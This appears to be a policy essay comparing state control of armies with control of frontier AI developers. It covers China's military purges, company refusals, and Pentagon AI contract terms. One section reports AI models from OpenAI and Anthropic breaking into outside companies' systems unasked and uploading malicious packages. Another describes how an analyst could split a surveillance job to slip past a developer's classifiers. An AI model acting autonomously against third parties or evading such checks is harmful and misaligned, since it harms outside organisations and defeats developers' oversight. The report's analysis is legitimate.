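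It is unclear why Zhang and Liu fell from power. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports the official findings that the two formed cliques, were disloyal to the party and took huge bribes in return for promotions. When the investigation began, an editorial in the army's newspaper accused them of trampling on the chairman responsibility system. Some analysts think the two men clashed with Xi over the pace of military modernisation. Outsiders cannot check any of these explanations, and corruption was so common that the leadership could have charged many other officers.

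The legislature removed both men from the state commission at the end of August, the Politburo expelled them on 21 September, and a Central Committee meeting in late October confirmed the expulsion of 33 civilian and military leaders. NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reports that 74% of the committee's members and alternates attended, the lowest rate since Mao's time by the analyst Neil Thomas's calculation. The committee promoted Zhang Shengmin, the only general left on the CMC, to the Politburo but did not announce anyone to fill the empty seats, according to ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026).

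In early December 2026 the commission still had only two members, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a former discipline official who has never commanded troops in the field. Deputies are running the Joint Staff and Political Work departments. Xi has begun to fill posts below the commission. The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reports that observers identified new theatre commanders at the October meeting from their insignia and seats. The next party congress, due in the second half of 2027, will choose a new leadership.

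The political scientist Jaehwan Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, says that a CMC of two people can no longer work as a party committee. Snape, who wrote soon after the January announcement, is more cautious. She argues that the chairman responsibility system had already weakened the other members, and that Xi can send orders through the operations centre to theatre commands with expertise of their own. Her argument is convincing on how Xi's orders would get out, but less reassuring on whether anyone would tell him that an order was a mistake.

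In Feaver's terms, Xi has made punishment likely and severe, but detection remains poor. The army's newspaper came close to admitting this in December, when the CMC issued new promotion rules that put loyalty first. Its commentary said that political loyalty is hard to assess, especially in "two-faced" officers who hide their motives, and blamed vague criteria, infrequent checks and limited tools, according to RTP's *China revê critérios de promoção militar para reforçar lealdade política*. The concession is striking because Xi had by then controlled senior promotions for more than a decade.

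### What the army's newspaper prints about AI

If Xi does not trust his commanders, he might hope software can make up for them. Researchers who studied the army's AI purchases have suggested that its leaders want decision-support systems partly for this reason. Jaehwan Lim studied the army's articles on the subject in the *PLA Daily*, the CMC's official newspaper.

He collected more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 on AI, command or party control. He then searched their full text for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority over AI if it explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or the responsibility for it. There were 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Their usual argument was that only a human can bear responsibility for war. They used the language of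 military operations more than 20 times as often as the language of party control.

Most of the 3.4-fold increase came from growth in the number of articles linking AI to command, which roughly tripled. Articles that mentioned AI or unmanned systems increased from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, and the share of them that affirmed the commander's authority rose only from just under 5% to about 6%. These figures suggest that the paper kept repeating its position while its coverage of AI expanded.

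Nothing appears in the *PLA Daily* without official approval, so it is good evidence of the army's official position. It cannot show what officers privately believe or how a headquarters uses its software, and keyword counts do not capture what each article meant by a phrase. Jaehwan Lim accepts these limits, but he also describes AI substitution as something imposed on the army against its stated view. That claim requires evidence of Xi's intentions, which a newspaper cannot provide.

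### Whether purges corrupt the data

Jaehwan Lim predicts that the purges will undermine the software meant to compensate for them. Lim expects officers who have watched their superiors disappear to report what the leadership wants to hear. Their inflated reports will then feed systems used for advice on readiness, logistics and personnel, whose output will repeat the errors but appear precise.

There is good evidence of false reporting. Disciplinary rules that the CMC issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". It is harder to show that the purges cause it. Li's commissars had reasons to hide failures long before the current campaign because they wanted promotion. A purge could even discourage lying if investigators punished it reliably. The effect depends on whether an officer has more to fear from admitting a weakness or from being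 caught hiding one, and no published data show which. The term "data fabrication" appeared in the *PLA Daily* six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, but this could mean more fabrication or a stronger effort against it.

Jaehwan Lim limits his claim to systems that rely on human reports. Software that recognises ships in satellite images or tracks submarines learns mainly from sensors, and a dishonest readiness report does not change what a camera records. The distinction is sound, so the purges threaten the army's targeting software much less than its planning software. But sensor-based systems still depend partly on people, who label images and write up test results, and even accurate sensor data from a scripted exercise shows an unrealistic battle. Conversely, the army could check a unit's claims against machine-collected records of fuel use or maintenance.

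He also searched for articles that connected purges, false reports and military AI, and found none. The paper often discusses data quality, in about 340 articles on AI, but treats it as an engineering problem. The lack of such articles may only mean that nobody can print such a criticism of Xi. Jaehwan Lim replies that an army cannot openly debate a problem it may not name. That is true, but the army could still work on the problem in classified channels. The chairman responsibility system includes procedures for verifying information, and outsiders do not know how well they work.

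His argument also applies to the December promotion rules. A *PLA Daily* commentary on 4 December called for faster use of digital and intelligent tools in personnel work so that the army can judge its officers better, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *解放军报：确保枪杆子始终掌握在对中共忠诚可靠者手中*. No sensor can measure loyalty, so such tools would have to rely largely on inspections, audits and colleagues' opinions, all of which come from people with their own careers to protect.

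## How controlling an AI firm differs from controlling an army

The American and Chinese armies answer to very different rulers, but in both countries the state pays the troops, chooses their commanders and can punish soldiers who refuse orders. The state has much less of this power over a frontier AI developer, at least in the United States, which is the table's example. Chinese firms have less freedom to refuse because, as CEPA points out, Chinese law requires them to support state objectives.

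| | Armed forces | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to obey | Disobeying a lawful order is a crime | No general duty; contracts and particular laws create specific ones |
| Freedom to quit | Leaving without permission is a crime | Staff can resign |
| Choice of leaders | The president nominates senior officers and the Senate confirms them | Founders, directors and shareholders choose |
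| Source of money | Congress | Investors and customers, including the government |
| Other customers | None | Businesses, consumers and other governments |
| Foreign staff and investors | Few foreign troops, no investors | Foreign staff, offices and shareholders |
| Secrecy | Civilian leaders can demand to see military secrets | The firm has trade secrets, and the military hides its operations from the firm |
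| Understanding of the technology | Military specialists know most of their equipment well | The developer knows its models best, but incompletely |
| Access to force | Overwhelming | No conventional weapons |

### Why a firm is harder to command

An American company has to obey the government only where a law or contract requires it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, for example, lets the government compel telecom providers to help it surveil foreigners abroad, but it does not let officials decide what a model may do in a weapon. A company can also sue the government and keep doing business while the court decides, whereas a general whom the president dismisses is unlikely to win back the command in court.

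Staff and investors can also leave. An engineer can resign by giving notice, while a soldier who walks out is a deserter. Some of the engineers are not American. Sofia Liguori, who resigned in October 2026 from Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, over its military work, is an Italian living in London, where DeepMind has its headquarters. A US president can put pressure on the parent company in California but has no power over her.

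An AI developer depends less on government money than an army does. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, reports put its likely value at close to $2 trillion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Its Pentagon contract was capped at $200 million, about a ten-thousandth of that. A contract and a market value measure different things, but the gap helps explain why cancelling a contract puts little pressure on such a company. Other customers can even punish a developer for obeying the government. When OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, some users boycotted ChatGPT, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for how the deal had looked and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

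A model also follows rules set by its maker. The magazine Compact applies to AI the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument that software regulates its users because engineers decide what it will let them do. A rifle manufacturer has no comparable influence over a soldier. The state could in principle inspect a model closely, but Feaver's theory predicts that it often won't. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that, under this theory, the harder an agent is to monitor, the less intrusively the principal will monitor it. Models are hard to monitor because few people outside the companies have the expertise.

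AI developers do not fully understand their own models. Samuel Marks, who leads a model-oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal post that researchers have no reliable way to align models, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour. A state could therefore have a company's complete obedience and still receive a model that does something neither wanted. Soldiers are also unpredictable, but an officer can question them, and they know they can be punished.

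Secrecy makes it harder for AI companies to supervise how the military uses their models, and for outsiders to supervise the companies. Google employees who opposed classified work argued that the company's representatives would be unable to find out how the military used its models (The Decoder, *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*). Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, warned that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing (Rai 2026, *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*).

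### Why a firm is also easier to command

Unlike an army, an AI developer has no troops to protect it, so a few police officers can carry out a court order to seize its computers. It also depends on things a government can restrict, including enormous amounts of electricity, advanced chips that few companies make, export licences for some of its sales, and security clearances for classified work.

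The large technology companies were on course to spend roughly $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). This spending weakens an AI company's threat to leave the United States. Data centres cannot move abroad within months, as researchers and investors can, so a company that has invested heavily in American ones has a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

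Competition also helps the government. A country normally has one army, but the United States has several frontier developers, and one may accept terms that another rejects. Scott Rutter, a retired army officer who criticises both sides of the Anthropic dispute in *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), notes that OpenAI completed a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exit. He argues that withdrawing does not remove the military's demand and may hand the work to a competitor with weaker commitments. The argument is persuasive when the rival's model is just as good, but refusal hurts the military when the rival's model is worse.

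### The obedience formula for a company

Feaver's condition for obedience needs one change to fit a company. A government can usually punish a general if it has the political strength, but a company can ask a court to cancel the punishment. So the firm complies when:

*gain from refusing < chance of detection × chance that the punishment survives in court × cost of punishment*

Suppose a developer would gain 10 by refusing a contract term, because it would keep its staff, its reputation and its own policy. It refuses openly, so the chance of detection is 1.0. It would lose 15 if the punishment survived in court, which has a 0.5 chance of happening. The expected penalty is 1.0 × 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, which is less than 10, so the firm refuses. The table changes one input at a time, and all the numbers are invented.

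| Situation | Gain | Detection | Survives in court | Cost | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 15 | 7.5 | Refuses |
| Clear law behind the punishment | 10 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 15 | 13.5 | Complies |
| Firm that relies heavily on the government | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | Complies |
| Staff who object less | 6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 15 | 7.5 | Complies |
| Firm that agrees but quietly delays | 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 15 | 3 | Evades the order |

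If the other numbers stay the same, the firm complies once the punishment has more than a two-thirds chance of surviving in court. Legislation can therefore matter as much as the size of the threat, because a modest penalty with a clear legal basis may deter more than a severe one that judges are likely to strike down.

The calculation assigns no loss to a firm that wins in court, but customers may leave while the case continues. If the firm in the first row would lose 6 even after a victory, its expected penalty is (0.5 × 15) + (0.5 × 6) = 10.5, and it complies. A government can therefore make a firm comply by threatening a punishment that it expects a court to overturn.

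Anthropic refused despite such a threat. It may have valued its limits highly, or it may have expected to win, and either explanation fits the formula. The formula also treats a company as a single decision-maker, but managers answer to investors and depend on employees, and these groups may want opposite things.

### Google and Project Maven

Google's employees showed in 2018 that their objections could influence the company's military work. In September 2017 Google had won a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Executives played it down as a $9 million deal, although the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2018). After the press revealed the contract in March 2018, more than 4,600 employees signed a petition against it and at least 13 resigned, Firstpost reports. On 1 June Google told staff that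 it would not renew the contract.

Google stopped working on Maven in March 2019, but the military kept the programme, which now operates under the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Google did not promise to refuse other military AI contracts. It did publish principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, but it removed that pledge in February 2025.

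A similar protest failed in April 2026. More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, urged Google to reject classified work, but the company signed a Pentagon deal the same day. The letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), current and former employees explained why staff were now in a weaker position. They said layoffs and automation had made engineers easier to replace, and Google had closed its internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff could have used to organise. They added that rivals had already agreed to similar terms, and that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had shown the risk of refusing.

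These explanations match the formula, since employees gain less from refusing and lose more by it. But they come from people on the losing side, and much of the difference may simply be that Google's management wanted the work. It told staff that it "proudly" supports the military, and in 2025 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, cited global competition in AI when the company dropped its pledge. Employees probably have more influence over managers who are still undecided.

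### Starlink near Crimea and Kherson

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, became essential to Ukrainian troops after Russia invaded in February 2022. That September, Ukraine planned a drone attack on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea and asked for coverage there. Musk refused and said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, according to DW's *Ukraine* (2023). The drones lost their signal and washed ashore. An adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky replied that the surviving ships had since fired missiles at Ukrainian cities.

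Musk told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that the policy restricting Starlink already existed before the night of the attack (Fortune, 2023). If so, SpaceX declined to extend a service rather than withdrawing one. Many accounts still say Musk switched Starlink off during the attack. That story comes from Isaacson's biography. Isaacson had thought Musk decided on the restriction that night, but he corrected the story within days of the first reports.

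A Reuters investigation, reprinted in Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), gives better evidence of a shutdown in a separate incident around 30 September 2022. Three people familiar with the order said that Musk told an engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. At least a hundred terminals lost their connection. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result, though Ukraine later captured the town. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without identifying any errors.

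SpaceX affected these operations without firing a weapon, because it controlled a service that Ukraine could not quickly replace. Ukraine had no authority over the company, and the reporting does not show that the US government ordered either decision. By June 2023 the Pentagon was paying for Starlink in Ukraine, so the US government had a contract to rely on, but a contract does not remove the dependence. In 2025, when the government had about $22 billion in contracts with SpaceX, Musk threatened during a dispute with President Trump to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had to consider whether it counted as notice of termination.

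A developer can have this kind of power only if the customer uses its model through a live service. Anthropic could not have done the same to the copies of Claude on classified networks, because it cannot switch them off.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Microsoft made a more formal decision in September 2025, when it withdrew services from an Israeli military unit. On 6 August the *Guardian* had reported that the Israeli army was using Microsoft's cloud to store huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The company's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and it opened a review nine days after the report.

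In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, says the company examined its own financial records, documents and messages rather than the customer's data, because of its privacy commitments. These records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including that the customer used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Smith argues that Microsoft is a company, not a government, and that, like every company, it decides what to offer its customers.

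Smith also acknowledged that the reporters had sources with information Microsoft could not obtain. Without those sources, the company might never have discovered the breach of its terms. Employee protests had also drawn attention to Microsoft's Israeli contracts, and about a dozen employees lost their jobs or were arrested over the protests, according to The New Arab.

Microsoft succeeded in enforcing its own policy, but the withdrawal probably did little to stop the surveillance and may have done no more than delay and inconvenience the unit, known as Unit 8200. The unit seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the *Guardian*'s first story, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services, according to a *Guardian* extract on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site.

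### Resignations in 2026

Several people left AI developers in 2026 because of military contracts. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March over its Pentagon deal. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation, according to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026). *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left in June over the company's new defence contracts. In July the DeepMind researcher Alex Turner published *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, which describes his failed attempt to stop Google's Pentagon agreement from inside. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the engineer,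 Liguori, combined sick leave with holiday to stop work when Google announced the agreement, and resigned six months later.

Google kept its contract throughout. OpenAI promised to change its deal, but it did so before Kalinowski resigned, in response to a wider backlash from customers and staff.

Others left over the danger of AI itself. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that both it and OpenAI were acting irresponsibly, and two senior colleagues who stayed at the company agreed publicly with some of his warnings. Benton explains in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he was moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In October the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urged others to follow.

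Employees who stay in their jobs and apply pressure together may achieve more. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called for tools to slow the automated development of AI. Partly in response, according to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had attacked real systems. The effect was limited, as OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

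Resignations are a flawed check because those who object most leave first, and their replacements may be more compliant. People who leave can speak more freely, though, and give legislators and the public information they would otherwise lack. Money could also affect who resigns. Anthropic's share sale made many employees millionaires, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Wealthy staff can afford to resign, but those still waiting for shares have a reason to stay.

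From a government's point of view, this check also raises a problem of legitimacy, because no voter elected the engineers and they can obstruct a lawful policy as easily as an abusive one. The same problem arose when American officers threatened to resign in large numbers under President Clinton. Engineers have a stronger claim to leave than officers do, because they never accepted a duty to serve.

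### The Wagner mutiny

Unlike an AI firm, a private organisation with weapons can resist the state by force. The Wagner Group, a Russian military company led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, fought for Russia in Ukraine while Prigozhin feuded with the defence ministry. In June 2023 the ministry ordered groups like his to sign contracts that would put them under its authority. Prigozhin refused, and on 23 June he began a mutiny.

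Estimates of Prigozhin's Wagner force range from 8,000 to 25,000 men. They took control of the southern city of Rostov-on-Don, sent a column towards Moscow and shot down Russian aircraft, killing at least 13 people. After about a day Prigozhin accepted a deal and turned back, and the authorities dropped the criminal charge against him. Two months later he died in a plane crash, which many observers suspect was an assassination. Part of Wagner joined Russia's National Guard.

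The state eventually prevailed, but for a day it had to negotiate with a contractor. In the formula's terms, Wagner's weapons lowered the chance of immediate punishment. No AI developer could have done the same. If a developer defied a final court order, the government might worry about losing the developer's researchers or services, but it would not face armed resistance.

### Whether a developer is really unarmed

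The models themselves complicate control of an AI firm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal security test, two of its models had broken into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three versions of Claude had compromised the systems of three organisations after a configuration error gave them internet access. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in its own safety framework. Rai adds that OpenAI agents had attacked the software repository RubyGems in May, uploading hundreds of malicious packages, and that Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

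Governments treat the ability to break into foreign networks as a military asset, so a developer with a model that can do this has something close to a weapon. Using it against the state would be difficult. Executives and engineers would have to commit serious crimes together, and any of them could report the plan. The model would run in data centres that the authorities could enter or disconnect. It could disrupt a government's computers but could not hold a city the way Wagner's mercenaries briefly did. The state also has its own cyber agencies and can buy models from the developer's rivals.

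A developer is therefore still unarmed in the sense that matters most for command, because it cannot stop the state from punishing it. That could change if one company had an unreleased model far better than anything available to the government. Officials might then be unable to detect what the company was doing or defend their networks against it, and they might hesitate to shut down a system the army had come to rely on.

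A more immediate difficulty is that a developer may not control its own models. In the incidents, nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had asked the models to attack outside companies. A general who loses control of a unit can order other soldiers to restrain it, but a developer has to find out from records what its model did. Anthropic's review grew to cover about 481 million transcripts. Even a lawful order to either company's chief executive would not have stopped the attacks as they happened.

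Automation may also weaken the check that employees provide. A developer has so far needed researchers willing to work, just as an army needs soldiers willing to fight. The anonymous DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said automation was already making internal resistance harder. If AI agents can do most of a developer's research, its managers will need the agreement of fewer people, and so will any government that controls the managers.

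## Contract terms on military use

The American government can seldom order AI developers to act, so it gets most of what it wants from them by contract. A contract usually starts from the developer's usage policy, and the two sides can negotiate exceptions, as Anthropic did when it let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations. The developer can also promise to follow certain future instructions, such as a request to loosen a model's filters, and this promise is the closest a contract comes to command.

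Such terms matter only if someone can detect a breach and respond to it. The Pentagon's rules for AI coding tools, which took effect in September 2026, give the government the right to audit and monitor how staff use the tools. Suppliers must also guarantee that they will not train outside models on government data, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The government also has more ways to end a contract. It can usually terminate "for default", when the supplier has broken the terms, or "for convenience", even when the supplier has done nothing wrong. A supplier can normally terminate only if the government breaches the contract, and it may have no way to detect a breach.

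### The January memorandum and the February deadline

Under Anthropic's July 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million, the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulations, operational planning and cyber operations. The company's two limits caused no public dispute for some months.

The Department of War (2026) changed its terms for every supplier in a strategy memorandum issued on 9 January. In it, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July. He also told the department to use models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military applications. New models were to reach the troops within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for future purchases. Hegseth accepted that moving quickly carried risks, but wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks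 of imperfect alignment". In a speech three days later, which LexBlog quotes, he defined responsible military AI as truthful AI that the department uses securely and within the law.

Six days before the memorandum, US forces had seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. In February the press reported that the forces had used Claude in the operation, but did not make clear what it had contributed. Anthropic and the Pentagon were already arguing over the new wording when the news drew attention to how little a supplier might know about such uses.

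Hegseth gave the company until Friday 27 February to accept. The day before, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused and explained the two limits:

- **Mass surveillance of Americans.** The government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei argued that AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale, and that the law has not caught up.
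- **Fully autonomous weapons.** Amodei defined these as weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. He accepted that they might one day prove critical to national defence, but said that current models were too unreliable to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, and the Pentagon had not taken up the offer.

He added that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation. The Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, designate the company a supply-chain risk and invoke the Defense Production Act.

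On the Friday, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Hegseth announced the designation, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic and the Pentagon kept talking for several more days. The Pentagon's formal letter of designation arrived on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, published the next day, Amodei (2026) described the talks as productive and said they had covered both a deal that kept the two limits and an orderly handover to another supplier.

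### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains the main published contract text, which allows the Pentagon to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes" on classified networks. OpenAI also named three uses it would not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Neither side released the whole contract at the time, and The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had to rely on the company's account of it.

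Much of the contract's published wording restates rules that already bound the Pentagon. It requires intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, and with the main surveillance statutes. It also bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". But the Pentagon's directive on these weapons calls for human judgment, which is a looser standard than control, so on a literal reading the clause may prohibit very little. Restating the law still has some value to OpenAI, because an illegal use also becomes a breach of contract and gives the company grounds to terminate.

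OpenAI argues that the contract fixes these standards as they stood at signing, so later changes in law or policy could not loosen them. The published wording only partly supports this, because the sentence on testing weapons gives the directive's date, January 2023, but the sentence on human control refers to law and policy without a date.

After criticism from customers and staff, OpenAI and the Pentagon added contract language on 2 March that prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. This is a real limit, because it rules out something the law appears to allow. OpenAI also said that the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use its models.

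Other limits are technical. OpenAI hosts the model in the cloud and runs its own classifiers, programs that can flag or block requests. Its employees with security clearance work alongside the military's users. These measures give OpenAI a chance to notice a forbidden use, which Anthropic lacked once it had delivered Claude. They do not depend on the Pentagon's lawyers agreeing with OpenAI's about what a clause means.

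Cloud hosting rules out weapons that must work without a connection, but not every weapon in which a model chooses the target. OpenAI says that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because that would require running them on the weapon itself. But CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Such software could run in a data centre and send coordinates to a drone.

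### What Google, xAI and others accepted

Google extended its existing Pentagon contract to classified networks in late April. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes contract wording obtained by the technology news site The Information. The parties agree that Google's AI is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision, and that the Pentagon "should not" use it for either. The contract also gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions.

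This wording is broader than OpenAI's in that it expressly includes target selection, but it is also much weaker. Experts told Nolan that it places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, pointed out that Google must help remove any safeguard of its own that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. OpenAI, by contrast, says that it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) draws the same contrast. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, and that other clauses might undermine its assurances.

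Google can still decline projects. Tom's Hardware reports that in February, after an internal ethics review, it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. That decision probably restricted the military use of its technology more than the surveillance and weapons clause does, though only for one project.

xAI also agreed to "all lawful use", and Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia later accepted comparable terms. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* describes the wording of all these deals as similar. This is true of the basic permission, but Bullock's comparison shows that two contracts with the same permission can leave a supplier with very different powers.

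### What "lawful" leaves open on weapons

Like the law, Pentagon policy does not ban autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The main policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A missile that homes in on a tank an operator has picked is semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it recognises is autonomous, even if someone watching could call it off.

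Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation. Nobody has to approve each shot, so a commander could exercise judgment by deciding where to release a drone, how long it operates and what kind of target it attacks.

The directive relies more on procedure than on prohibition. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. The weapons must also pass realistic tests against an enemy trying to defeat them. Some systems are exempt from the senior review, including supervised ones that defend a base or a crewed ship by shooting down incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of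 urgent military need. Congress must be told of any waiver, and of any change to the directive within 30 days, but these provisions give it no power to block either.

The directive also does not cover autonomous cyber operations or systems that are not weapons. A language model that ranks possible targets for an officer might fall outside it, depending on whether the Pentagon treats the software as part of a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" has become a serious problem as the Pentagon puts AI into more of its systems.

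Policy is also changing, and a supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" is agreeing to the future policy as well as the present one. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The military had already revised its targeting guidance in April, without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*), the new text describes possible future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, and states that future wars "may require" completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The two statements are compatible, because the official was describing current practice and the guidance covers future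 systems. In the autumn Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous warfare (C4ISRNET, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026).

### Purchased location data under each set of terms

Many phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers sell the records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to demand a person's location history from a phone company. That case did not involve data the government had bought, and the legal experts Nolan consulted say the law currently allows agencies to buy such data and analyse it with AI.

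Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of location records for two million phones in an American city. It asks a model to find every phone that was near a demonstration one evening, work out where each one is kept overnight, and match those addresses to names. The model returns a list of 4,000 people. No official has followed anyone or opened a private message, and a team of analysts might have needed months to do the same work. Brokers sell the kinds of data used in each step.

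| Terms | Does the wording prohibit the search? | What could the supplier do? |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" alone | Only if the search is illegal | Very little |
| Anthropic's limits | Yes, as mass surveillance of Americans | End the contract, if it found out |
| OpenAI, 27 February | Probably not, if the purchase and search are lawful | Block the request with its own classifiers |
| OpenAI, 2 March | Yes, if the surveillance is deliberate | Block the request or end the contract |
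| Google | It "should not" happen | Object, but not veto it |

The Pentagon may face obstacles even in the case described in the first row. OpenAI's contract cites department directives that require a defined foreign-intelligence purpose for handling private information, so an intelligence unit interested only in protesters might break internal rules. However, the department can rewrite those rules, and a suspicion that foreign agents had helped organise the protest might count as such a purpose.

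The limits that do prohibit the search also have weak points. Anthropic's limit prohibits only "mass" surveillance. A list of 4,000 names would seem to qualify, but a search for one person might not, even though it would run through the same two million records. OpenAI's March wording has no such threshold, so it protects even a single American, but it applies only to "deliberate" tracking. If the office were looking for ten foreign agents and kept the other names as a by-product, its lawyers could argue that it had not deliberately monitored any Americans.

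Technical enforcement would also be difficult. A classifier might receive only columns of coordinates and device numbers, with nothing to show that the government had bought them or that the phones belonged to Americans. An analyst could also split the job into steps that look innocent. OpenAI's cleared employees might recognise the pattern if they were working with that office. If a filter did stop the search, the Pentagon would have a reason to request a different one under Google's terms.

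### New terms in June 2026

The dispute with Anthropic led to broader rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, directs national security agencies to make sure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or disable, degrade or materially change it without the government's approval. Contract clauses are one way to do this. Musk's decisions about Starlink in Ukraine show why a government would want such a rule.

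A static copy of Claude on a classified network already meets much of this requirement, because Anthropic cannot switch it off. OpenAI's arrangement is harder to reconcile with the memorandum, because OpenAI runs the model in the cloud and controls filters that can block a request. The government therefore has most reason to resist the safeguards that make OpenAI's limits easier to enforce.

The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. This applies to subcontractors too, though agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to end contracts with companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The text is somewhat narrower, since it requires repeated conduct and does not mention usage policies. A supplier considering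 asking for a limit would still have reason to worry about the broader reading.

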